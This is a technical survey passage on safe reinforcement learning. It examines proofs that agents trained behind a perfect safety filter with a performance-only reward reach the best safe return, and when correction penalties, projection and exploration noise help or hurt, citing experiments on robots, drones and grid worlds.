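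The safety claim follows by induction. Training starts in $\Omega^*$, and at each step the filter executes a safe action, which leads only to states in $\Omega^*$. Training therefore never leaves $\Omega^*$, even if an untrained network proposes actions at random.

The convergence claim rests on the same idea as Alshiekh and colleagues' argument, that the filtered process is an ordinary decision process because the filter never changes. The learner trains on the naive records described earlier.

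The optimality claim compares two equations. In any decision process, the best return from a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future return that an action can give. For the filtered process this means

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\ \Bigl\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

where the next state $s'$ follows from executing $\phi(s,a)$. As the proposal $a$ runs through all actions, the executed action runs through exactly the safe ones. No unsafe action gets through, and the agent can have any safe action executed by proposing it. The equation is therefore the same as

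$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\ \Bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

which defines the return of the best safe policy. With discounting and bounded rewards, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal. A policy's return in the filtered process is also, by construction, the return that its executed actions earn in the original process. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in one is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the other. The reward in this proof can be any bounded function of state and action, and it needs no safety term.

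### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent stays in the same state until it fails, and the discount factor is 0.9. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives a reward of 2, and neither causes failure. Action C gives a reward of 25 but causes failure, after which the agent receives no more reward.

Choosing A forever gives a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and choosing B forever gives 20. Choosing C immediately gives 25, and waiting lowers the return, since B followed by C gives $2 + 0.9 \times 25 = 24.5$. With a performance-only reward and no filter, the best policy is therefore to fail immediately.

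A perfect filter blocks C. The best return $V$ then satisfies $V = 2 + 0.9V$, so $V = 20$, and the agent reaches it by always choosing B. Proposing C cannot improve on this. If the fallback action is A, proposing C once and then always choosing B gives $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$. If the fallback is B, proposing C gives 20, the same as proposing B.

Now suppose the filter is too strict and also blocks B. Only A remains, so the best return falls to 10. The filter would block B regardless of the reward or the amount of training, so recovering the lost return requires a more permissive filter.

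An over-cautious filter that blocked A instead of B would not reduce performance. Performance falls when the filter blocks actions that the best safe policy needs, regardless of how many other safe actions it blocks. Oh and colleagues say their result holds for a "sufficiently permissive" filter, although the theorem itself assumes a perfect one. The looser wording is justified if "sufficiently permissive" means that the filter permits every action the best safe policy takes. This is hardest to achieve in tasks such as racing, where the best policy stays close to the limit and a cautious filter is most likely to intervene.

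The example also shows that a safety term can lower task return. Suppose the designer subtracts 1.5 from the reward for B because B comes close to failure. B then yields only 0.5 per step, so the agent chooses A and its task return falls to 10, as it did under the over-cautious filter. A correction penalty does not have this effect under a perfect filter, because an agent that always proposes B is never corrected and still gets a return of 20. The theorem therefore shows that a correction penalty is unnecessary for the best policy, but not that it is harmful.

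### Which training set-ups the theorem covers

The theorem covers set-up B, in which the agent trains with a performance-only reward behind the filter and keeps the same filter at deployment. It does not cover set-up A, in which engineers add the filter only after training. In the example, an agent trained without a filter learns to choose action C. A perfect filter added later keeps the agent safe, but the agent's return then depends on the filter's fallback action, which its training did not account for. The return is 20 if the fallback is action B and 10 if the fallback is action A.

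Even in set-up B, the theorem does not establish how long training takes. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work. The theorem would still hold if a correction penalty made learning a thousand times faster.

The theorem also concerns the actions the filter executes, not the ones the agent proposes. When the fallback is B, an agent that always proposes C is optimal, even though the filter corrects it every time. Oh and colleagues mention earlier reports of policies that keep triggering the filter and make the system oscillate. An optimal policy avoids this oscillation if it lowers the reward, but it can still move jerkily if the reward doesn't penalize jerky motion.

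### Whether a perfect filter exists

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that a perfect filter exists and that engineers can build it. Under the definition, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading out of $\Omega^*$. If gusts of wind have no upper limit, every action by a drone near a wall may carry some risk, and $\Omega^*$ can be empty. Designers can assume a maximum gust, but the guarantee then holds only while gusts stay within that limit.

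With zero tolerated risk, a classical shield enforces safety and permits every safe policy, although it may block most actions. A shield could tolerate a small risk instead, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any tolerated risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are processes in which no shield can both enforce safety and permit every safe policy.

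Their counterexample has five states. A coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, and each room offers one harmless action and one fatal action. The tolerated risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms dies half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always dies. The shield observes which room the agent has entered, but not what the agent would have done in the other. It must therefore either permit the fatal action in both rooms, which permits the policy that always dies, or block it in at least one, which blocks a policy that meets the limit.

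Heck and colleagues also show that some safe shields are as permissive as possible, meaning that permitting any additional policy would make them unsafe. But there are generally many such shields, and each excludes different safe policies. In the coin example, one shield permits the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. The better choice depends on where the reward is, so the designer can no longer build the shield without considering the task.

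An agent can avoid this problem by declaring its plans in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget and require it to divide the budget among the possible next states whenever it acts. In the coin example, the agent could assign all of its risk to the left room and none to the right, for an average risk of 50%. This gives the shield the missing information about the other room. They prove that, with the task reward unchanged, the best policy in this enlarged process matches the best safe policy, up to an error that shrinks as the risk estimates improve.

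This result appeared in March 2025, seven months before Oh and colleagues described theirs as the first proof that filtering need not reduce the best achievable return. The earlier proof covers only processes with finitely many states, while the later one also covers continuous states and actions. The agent in the earlier proof also has more to learn, because it must decide how to allocate its allowed risk as well as how to act.

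### Filters built from data or approximations

Both proofs assume a correct filter, and building one normally requires knowing how the system behaves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates that behaviour from samples. It calculates a range of plausible probabilities for each transition, and the shield guards against the worst combination within those ranges.

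This makes the shield cautious when data are scarce. If an action has caused no failures in 100 trials, the standard 95% interval they use still allows a failure probability of up to 3.6%. After 10,000 such trials, the upper limit is about 0.04%. The limit never reaches zero, so samples alone cannot establish that an action is safe. The researchers therefore assume either that they know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a certain probability.

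They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With few samples, the agents earned less than they could have, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were too wide to construct a shield. With more samples, the returns approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high returns on little data, but it frequently missed the safety target. The tests used only three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes per measurement, so they show the general trend better than the exact failure rates.

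A perfect filter is also hard to compute for large systems, even when a simulator is available. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and the drone described earlier has twelve. They therefore used neural networks to approximate the filter in their experiments, and one of their two versions let some violations through.

Small errors in a learned filter can add up. *ProSh* (2025) studies a shield that relies on a learned estimate of future safety costs, with a budget $d$ on the expected cost. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\Delta$, shielded policies can match the best return available within the budget, provided that they start with an allowance of $d + 2\Delta$. But the proven limit on their actual cost is

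$$d + 2\Delta + \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.01, the cost could exceed the budget by as much as 1.02. This is a worst-case bound, and actual overruns may be much smaller.

The three-action example shows why a filter that is nearly perfect may not be good enough. Suppose it misses C once in every hundred proposals, and otherwise executes B. An agent that always proposes C then has a return of

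$$V = 0.01 \times 25 + 0.99\,(2 + 0.9V) \approx 20.5$$

This is higher than the 20 it would get from B, so the best policy is to keep proposing C until the filter misses it, which takes 100 steps on average. If the fallback were A, the agent would lose some reward each time it was blocked, and B would still be best unless the filter missed more than one proposal in six. A fallback that earns less than the best safe action can therefore discourage unsafe proposals without any penalty in the reward.

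### The remaining assumptions

The theorem requires every training episode to start in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter has no defined behaviour outside that set, where no policy can guarantee safety. Simulators can easily ensure a safe start. In a real car, the driver might hand over control when already going too fast for the next bend, and the episode would then start outside $\Omega^*$.

The dynamics and the reward must also stay the same over time. Worn brakes lengthen a car's stopping distance and shrink $\Omega^*$, so a filter computed for new brakes will eventually approve unsafe actions. A change of task is less of a problem, because the filter depends only on the dynamics and the failure set. Engineers can reuse the same filter across tasks, but they have to train a new policy for each.

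The proof requires deploying the agent with the same filter it trained with, because switching even to another perfect filter can lower its return. Suppose an agent trains with B as the fallback and learns to propose C at every step, for a return of 20. If engineers then switch to a perfect filter whose fallback is A, the agent stays safe but its return drops to 10. Engineers who update a fallback controller may therefore have to retrain the agent, even if the new controller is just as safe.

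Finally, training has to find a nearly optimal policy. The theorem's optimality claim assumes such a policy and does not guarantee that an algorithm will find one. The convergence claim preserves existing guarantees under their original conditions, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration of states and actions. Oh and colleagues name Q-learning with a table of values as one algorithm it covers. Deep neural networks generally have no comparable guarantee of reaching the optimum, with or without a filter. For the large networks that control most modern robots, the theorem therefore describes the best possible outcome of training rather than the likely one.

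### Contests between robots

The assumption of fixed dynamics fails when an opponent is also learning, because the result of an action then depends on the opponent's changing policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to two-player contests. Three of the four researchers who proved the original theorem also worked on the extension.

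The proof concerns a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player who breaks a safety rule loses immediately. If both break a rule at the same moment, a tie-breaking rule assigns the fault to exactly one. Each player has a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The theorem is that a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, executed through the same filters, is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies.

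The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game. But then the original pair of policies would not be an equilibrium in the filtered game.

The theorem is limited to safe policies, so it does not rule out that a reckless opponent could gain an advantage. The filters also have to guard against a reckless opponent even when the real one is careful. A robot may therefore have to give up a gap that would be safe against a careful rival, because a reckless one could ram it there.

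Wu and colleagues tested the approach with simulated four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line first, and loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies with this filter active and no penalty for its corrections. The reward is performance-only in a loose sense, since the rules already count a safety violation as a defeat.

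They compared the result with four methods that handle safety during training without a filter. One ends the episode at a violation, one uses a fixed penalty for violations, and the other two are CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. They tested each method both without a filter and with the learned filter added after training. The table gives tournament results for the symmetric game and win rates for a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

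| Training method | Filter during play | Wins, symmetric game | Games without own violation, symmetric game | Wins, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% |
| Early termination | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% |
| Early termination | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| Violation penalty | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% |
| Violation penalty | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
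| CPO | No | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% |
| CPO | Yes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every method safer in the symmetric game and changed each method's win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attacking and defending game, it lowered the win rate of three of the four methods, by 22 points for early termination. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct. This fits the theory, which guarantees a good return only for agents that train with the filter they will use.

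The policies trained behind the filter were also the hardest to exploit in the symmetric tournament. Their strongest opponent won only 11 percentage points more of its games against them than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. The opponents included some that played without a filter. The measure covers only opponents in the tournament, so one trained specifically to beat these policies might do better.

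A human then played against a real robot, with ten trials per method in each role. The robot trained behind the filter scored in seven attacks and held out until time ran out in seven defences. The best of the other methods, early termination without a filter, scored in five and held out in six. With so few trials, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The tournament gives strong evidence for training with the filter on, but it does not test whether adding a correction penalty would have helped, because no policy trained with both. The learned filter was also far from perfect, since robots that trained with it still broke a safety rule in one game out of ten. The theorem does not cover such a filter, and Wu and colleagues describe guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

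## Why training can still need a correction penalty

The proof for performance-only rewards does not establish which actions the agent will propose or whether training will find the best policy. A correction penalty can help with both, even when the filter makes no mistakes. The penalty can also lower the agent's performance, depending on how random the policy is.

### Ties between safe and unsafe proposals

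In the three-action example, proposing the fatal action C earns as much as proposing B if the filter falls back on B. If the agent starts by proposing A, B and C with equal probability, and training follows the exact gradient of the return, the probability of A falls towards zero. By symmetry, the probabilities of B and C each approach one half. The resulting policy is optimal, but the filter corrects it on half of all steps. Without the filter, it would fail after two steps on average.

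The tie disappears if the filter falls back on A, so the agent learns to avoid C from task performance alone. It also disappears if the filter falls back on a random safe action, an option Krasowski and colleagues describe, because C would then be worth 19.5 and B 20. Whether the agent learns to rely on the verifier therefore depends on the fallback action, even when every filter compared is perfect.

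Alshiekh and colleagues let their shield replace an unsafe action with any safe one, as long as the choice is fixed. They also suggest having the agent rank several actions, so that the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This gives the agent more control, but an agent that ranks an unsafe action C first and a safe action B second still executes B and earns the same task reward as an agent that ranks B first.

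A good fallback can even teach the agent to make unsafe proposals. Suppose that early in training the agent has tried A and C but not yet B. If the fallback is B, C has earned 2 and A has earned 1, so training makes C more likely.

Any correction penalty breaks the tie. With the flat penalty of 0.001 from the spacecraft docking experiments, an agent that always proposes C loses 0.01 in total, so its return is 19.99 instead of 20. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a general version for a process that ends at the first intervention. If interventions carry a negative reward and the intervention rule always leaves the agent some permitted action, no optimal policy triggers an intervention. This holds for a penalty of any size, but the size still affects learning, because a learner with noisy estimates can easily miss a difference of 0.01 in a return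 of 20.

The tie argument assumes that the learner credits the result to the action it proposed. Langlois and Everitt (2021) found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that not every algorithm does. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the reward they collect, take changes to the agent's actions fully into account. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can ignore those changes and move toward the policy that would be best if every chosen action were carried out unchanged.

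A learner of the second kind, which credits the executed action, gets no evidence about C because a perfect filter never lets C execute, so its estimate for C never changes. If the estimate starts at 0, the agent soon stops proposing C, but if it starts at 100, the agent proposes C forever. A neural network would instead extrapolate from the executed actions, which is no more reliable.

### How projection flattens the reward

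Projection creates ties across a whole range of actions. Suppose an action is a single number, actions up to 1 are safe, and the task reward depends on the executed action $\bar a$:

$$r = -(\bar a - 0.5)^2$$

The best action is 0.5, well inside the safe range. If the policy proposes 3, the executed action is 1 and the reward is −0.25. Proposing 2.9 or 2 would earn the same reward, so the gradient of the reward is zero and the learner gets no signal to change its proposal.

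A correction penalty of $\alpha(a-1)^2$ restores a slope. At a proposal of 3, the slope is

$$-2\alpha(a-1) = -4\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, proposals of 3, 2 and 1 score −0.65, −0.35 and −0.25, so the learner moves down towards 1. Near 1, random exploration often produces safe proposals, and the task reward then moves the learner to 0.5.

Exploration could in principle make a penalty unnecessary. But if the policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its proposal of 3, only about one proposal in 32,000 falls below 1. With a standard deviation of 1, about one in 44 does. A penalty is therefore most useful when the distance from the proposals to the safe range is large compared with the noise.

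Markgraf and colleagues describe how this action aliasing works when an action has several components. If the set of safe actions is convex, all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to its boundary project to the same point. Projecting to a corner loses more information. Suppose an action has two components and neither may exceed 1. The filter turns (3, 0.2) into (1, 0.2), so changing the second component still changes the executed action. It turns (3, 2) into (1, 1), so small changes to either component have no effect.

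How much performance is lost by training without a correction penalty depends on where the best safe action lies. If the filter limits actions to a maximum of 1 and the reward rises with the executed action, a policy that proposes 3 still executes the best safe action, 1. The agent relies on the filter but loses no reward. Performance suffers when the best action lies inside the safe set, away from its boundary, as in many balancing tasks, where the safest state is also the goal.

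Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with one fixed state of a simulated balancing drone. They first trained a critic, a network that predicts the return from each action, and then trained a policy for 50 gradient steps to increase the predicted return. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With a filter that projected unsafe actions into the safe set, the policy's proposals stayed outside that set, and projecting them did not give the best action either. In this example, the filter made the task harder to learn even though the best action was already safe.

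### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Engineers can build projection into training in two ways. They can make it part of the environment, as in the proof for performance-only rewards, so that the critic evaluates the agent's proposed actions. Or they can make it the last layer of the policy network, so that the critic evaluates the executed actions and the learner differentiates through the projection.

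Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. In each, the agent observes a state and proposes an action, the filter projects it, and the environment responds. The versions differ only in where they divide this sequence, so any policy in one has a counterpart in the other that executes the same actions.

The gradient disappears in both versions, but for different reasons. When the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic predicts the same return for all proposals that project to the same action, so the critic is flat across those proposals. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions and need not be flat. But moving the proposal perpendicular to the boundary doesn't change the executed action, so the derivative of the projection is zero in that direction.

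Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, had already derived this derivative. Let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy with parameters $\theta$ that gives one definite proposal in each state, and let $\pi_\theta^{\perp}$ be the same policy after projection. If the boundaries of the safe set are flat, then

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta^{\perp} = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\, M, \qquad M = N N^{\top}$$

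The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which the executed action can still move along the boundary. In the example with two components, the matrices for the proposals (3, 0.2) and (3, 2) are

$$M_{(3,\,0.2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{(3,\,2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Gros and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different mistake, leaving out $M$. An algorithm that does this updates the policy as if the executed action could cross the boundary, so its gradient is generally biased. Including $M$ removes the bias but can't restore the missing direction. At (3, 2), the correct gradient of the task return contributes nothing, so even computing it exactly would not bring the proposal back into the safe set.

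Policies that choose actions at random need a different correction. If proposals follow a normal distribution centred on the safety limit, half of them fall beyond it, and projection moves that half onto the limit. The executed actions then have no ordinary probability density at the limit, so the usual gradient formula no longer applies. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still unbiased if the learner uses the probability of the original proposal and the value of the executed action. This supports using the naive record for such algorithms, because a safe-action record discards the original proposal.

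Building on that result, Markgraf and colleagues show that the choice between the two versions sometimes makes no difference. If an algorithm uses a random policy and a critic that rates states rather than actions, both versions make identical updates at every step when they start from the same point.

For deterministic policies, it matters whether the filter is part of the policy. The critic is completely flat outside the safe set only when it is perfect. A slightly wrong critic may still have some slope there, which can happen to point in a useful direction. The derivative of the projection, however, is missing regardless of the critic's accuracy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy, and their benchmarks confirmed this.

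### When the learner ignores the projection

Q-learning has another problem with projection, which Gros and colleagues also analysed. Suppose a machine has two commands, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the value of using them together is

$$Q(u_1,u_2) = -(u_1-2)^2 - (u_2-u_1)^2$$

The second command should match the first, and the best pair is (2, 2). If $u_1$ may not exceed 1, projection lowers the first command to 1 but leaves the second at 2. The resulting pair, (1, 2), is worth −2, while the best safe pair, (1, 1), is worth −1.

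This does not contradict the proof for performance-only rewards. In the proof, the learner evaluates each proposal by what happens after filtering, so it would find that proposing (1, 1) is better than (2, 2). The loss occurs when the learner instead estimates the values of executed actions, picks the one with the highest estimate without regard to safety, and relies on the filter to correct an unsafe choice.

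Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the highest-value action only among safe actions. The filter then never has to correct the agent's proposals, so a correction penalty would be unnecessary. But the learner needs a searchable description of the safe set, and this same requirement makes action masking difficult with continuous actions.

### Where to put the penalty

When the filter is part of the environment, the designer can subtract the correction penalty from the reward. The critic then predicts future penalties along with future task rewards, so the agent also learns to avoid safe actions that lead to later corrections. For example, a car might slow down before a bend because entering it fast would lead to several corrections.

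Changing the reward doesn't work when the filter is part of the policy, because it can't restore the missing derivative of the projection. Researchers instead add a term to the training objective that penalises the distance between the proposal and its projection. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this term ignores later corrections and can pull the proposal only as far as the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, the term's slope shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches 1, so a policy without noise would stop there even though the best action is 0.5.

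Their alternative is a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of future correction penalties from the agent's proposal. The policy learns to increase the task return predicted by the first critic and reduce the future corrections predicted by the second. In their illustrations, this let the policy move past the boundary into the interior of the safe set.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot with a filter in the policy, but still adds an "anticipation loss" that teaches the policy to need fewer corrections. The filter relies on a learned prediction of whether the robot will fall within the next several steps. That prediction can be wrong, which is a reason to reduce corrections, and this reason would not apply if the filter were perfect.

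### Why the penalty can be free

A penalty for crashing or driving close to obstacles can change which policy is best. A correction penalty need not. Let $J(\pi)$ be the task return behind the filter, and let $\bar a_t$ be the action executed at step $t$. With the penalty, the agent maximises

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = J(\pi) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert a_t - \bar a_t\rVert^2\right]$$

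Any policy with the highest task return can be changed to propose the actions the filter would have executed. The filter accepts these proposals, so the agent behaves as before and receives the same task reward with no penalty. No policy can do better, since the penalty can only reduce the return. The highest value of $J_\alpha$ therefore equals the highest value of $J$, whatever the weight $\alpha$.

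Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also say that an optimal policy would never propose an action that leads to a correction. They add that the weight affects behaviour in practice, and that training may still produce a policy that proposes unsafe actions.

The argument also holds for an over-cautious filter, as long as the filter would accept each action it executes. The penalty then causes no loss beyond what the filter's caution already causes. But the argument only holds if the policy can propose the corrected actions itself, and there are two common reasons why it might not be able to.

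A correction penalty can hurt performance when the policy is too simple. Suppose the state $s$ lies between 0 and 1, the ideal command is $2s$, and commands above 1 are unsafe. If the policy can only multiply the state by a constant, the best constant is 2. Its commands are then ideal up to $s = 0.5$, and beyond that the filter holds them at 1, the best safe value. With a correction penalty, the agent learns a smaller constant, which makes its commands too weak in the lower half of the range. A large neural network can learn to level off at 1 by itself, so this problem should usually be small.

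The other reason is exploration noise, which can be much more costly.

### The price of noise

Suppose the reward equals the executed action and actions above 1 are unsafe. The policy outputs a mean proposal $m$, and the training algorithm adds normally distributed noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. Projection reduces every proposal above 1 to 1. Without noise, the agent would propose 1, earn the maximum reward and incur no correction penalty. With noise, a mean of 1 leads to a correction on half of all steps, and the agent can reduce the penalty only by lowering the mean.

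Raising the mean slightly increases the executed action only when the proposal is below 1, and increases the penalty only when it is above 1. The best mean balances the two effects:

$$P(a < 1) = 2\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(a-1,\,0)\right]$$

The table gives the solution for three weights. The last column shows what the agent would execute if engineers switched off the noise after training.

| Weight α | Best mean proposal | Average executed action | Share of proposals corrected | Executed action without noise |
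|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.97 | 88% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 54% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 16% | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the agent can bring the average executed action arbitrarily close to 1 by raising the mean. A mean of 2 gives an average of 0.996, but with a correction on about 98% of steps. A penalty weight of 10 makes corrections much rarer but reduces the reward by more than half. The penalty now involves a trade-off because no available policy both executes 1 on average and avoids corrections.

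Turning off the noise removes some of this loss. With a weight of 1, the mean proposal is slightly above the limit, so without noise the agent executes an action of 1, the limit. This holds for any weight up to about 1.25. With a weight of 10, the agent has learned to aim at 0.50 and continues to do so after the noise is turned off.

Less noise during training also helps. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 10, the average executed action is about 0.95. If the algorithm can learn the amount of noise as well as the mean, it can avoid the loss entirely by reducing the noise to zero and proposing 1. But the penalty then rewards the agent for exploring less, which can be harmful if it has not yet found the best way to do the task. Algorithms that deliberately keep some randomness in the policy can't avoid the loss this way.

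These numbers come from a task with a single decision and a best action exactly at the limit, where noise causes the most trouble. If the best action were 0.5 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no proposal would exceed 1, and the penalty would hardly matter. The conflict is worst in tasks like racing or the drone's figure-eight, where the best actions lie near the limit.

### Why a violation penalty is no substitute

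A violation penalty would avoid the loss from noise, but only because it never applies behind a perfect filter. Without a filter, the size of the penalty matters. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) analyses how large a penalty for reaching a failure state must be before the best policy under the penalised reward is both safe and optimal for the constrained task. In the three-action example, C earns 25 and B earns a total of 20, so the penalty for failure has to exceed 5. Behind a perfect filter that falls back on B, choosing C earns 20 however large the penalty is.

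The same applies to a constrained algorithm that counts violations as its cost. The measured cost is always zero, so with any positive budget the algorithm lowers its multiplier to zero and then trains on the task reward alone. To discourage unsafe proposals, the designer has to count corrections instead. The budget then limits how much the filter may correct the agent, and the algorithm finds the penalty weight. Exploration noise can still force the agent to give up reward to stay within that budget.

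## Experiments with the verifier left on

A correction penalty can help training even behind a perfect filter, but it can also reduce performance when the agent's actions are noisy. Experiments give a rough idea of how large these effects are, some by comparing training with and without a filter, others by comparing filtered agents with and without a penalty. In all of them, the filtered agents keep their filter during testing.

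### Training with and without a filter

In early tests, filters seldom slowed learning and often sped it up. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive clockwise round a block, on a map 480 pixels square. The car moved three pixels per step, and a neural network chose one of eight headings. The car received a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for driving the wrong way or hitting a wall. Hitting a wall also restarted the car. The filter, called a shield, detected only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car improved over time but was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car, which received no penalty when the shield corrected it, learned faster and never crashed.

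On the hot-water tank, two standard algorithms found the best policy with and without the shield, but much faster with it. The shield made no difference to the score in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. There, it made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board.

Krasowski and colleagues found that their filtered agents converged about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, and earned more reward early in training. They suggest that a filter speeds up learning by leaving the agent fewer actions to explore. An unfiltered agent may benefit, however, from learning more about the environment by trying unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues also cite *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019), in which a projecting filter sped up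 learning on a pendulum and a car-following task.

These comparisons count training steps, and a filter can make each step slower. The tank's shield adds almost no time during training because an algorithm computes it in advance, but a projecting filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. With the version of their filter that simulates ahead before approving an action, training caused no violations, and the final returns equalled or exceeded those of the unfiltered baselines. This is what the theorem predicts, although the filter only approximated a perfect one. But no agent trained with both a filter and a correction penalty, so the experiment did not test whether a penalty would have raised the returns further. The 2026 robot tournament by Wu and colleagues also lacks this comparison.

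Comparing returns can also mislead when the reward favours unsafe behaviour, because an unfiltered agent can score higher by collecting rewards that no safe agent could. The fair comparison is with the best safe policy, which researchers can rarely compute. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) included tasks with this kind of reward in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. Their filter replaces unsafe actions with a fallback action, and a theorem prover checks the rules that define which actions are safe. The filtered agents avoided all unsafe behaviour and still earned competitive rewards.

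### Adding a correction penalty

In two grid worlds, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The robot learned with a table that held a value for each move in each state. In some versions, it ranked three moves for the shield to choose from, which let it learn more from each step. If all three were unsafe, it could update four entries, one for each proposed move and one for the move the shield executed instead.

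The smaller world was a 9 by 9 grid with walls and four bombs. The robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A shielded robot with three ranked moves and a correction penalty reached the maximum reward, and so did an unshielded robot. An unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe moves did not reach it.

In the larger world of 15 by 9 squares, an opponent circled the centre. The only shielded robot to find the best path was the one that proposed three ranked moves and was not penalised for corrections. Shielded robots that were penalised for corrections, or that proposed only one move, settled on worse paths.

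The penalty should not have made the best path less attractive, because the robot received it only for moves the shield rejected. The penalised robots may have needed more training, or the result may be partly due to chance. Alshiekh and colleagues do not state how many runs their curves represent.

Krasowski and colleagues made a broader comparison, in which agents had to hold an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point. The quadrotor moved only in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five learning algorithms, counting the continuous and discrete versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) separately, and used ten seeds for each. Random disturbances pushed the quadrotor, and the filter allowed an action only if the quadrotor would stay in a precomputed safe set under every disturbance in the model.

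The correction penalty was constant, regardless of the size of the correction. On the quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that agents trained with this penalty had the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, averaged over the five algorithms. This was true both for projection and for replacement with a random safe action.

The penalised agents also beat the average of the unfiltered ones, but that average was easy to beat because three of the five unfiltered algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96% in tests after training.

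Results also differ greatly between the algorithms, which the average does not show. The table shows their test results on the quadrotor with the projecting filter. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over 30 test episodes.

| Algorithm | Actions | Reward, no penalty | Reward, with penalty | Intervention rate, no penalty | Intervention rate, with penalty |
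|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Continuous | −0.31 ± 0.10 | −0.33 ± 0.07 | 47% | 44% |
| PPO | Discrete | −0.34 ± 0.14 | −0.24 ± 0.13 | 46% | 2% |
| TD3 | Continuous | −0.25 ± 0.05 | −0.22 ± 0.03 | 26% | 26% |
| DQN | Discrete | −0.09 ± 0.06 | −0.05 ± 0.00 | 12% | 0% |
| SAC | Continuous | −0.20 ± 0.01 | −0.19 ± 0.00 | 52% | 49% |

The penalty raised the reward for four of the five algorithms, but no gain was larger than the standard deviation of the reward without the penalty. The intervention rate fell sharply only for the two algorithms with discrete actions, which accounted for about nine tenths of the total drop.

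The constant penalty probably explains this pattern. An agent with a short list of actions can compare their values directly, so even a small penalty can make a safe action look better than an unsafe one. With continuous actions, a slightly unsafe proposal gets the same penalty as a very unsafe one, so the agent can't tell from the penalty which way to adjust its proposal, and action aliasing remains.

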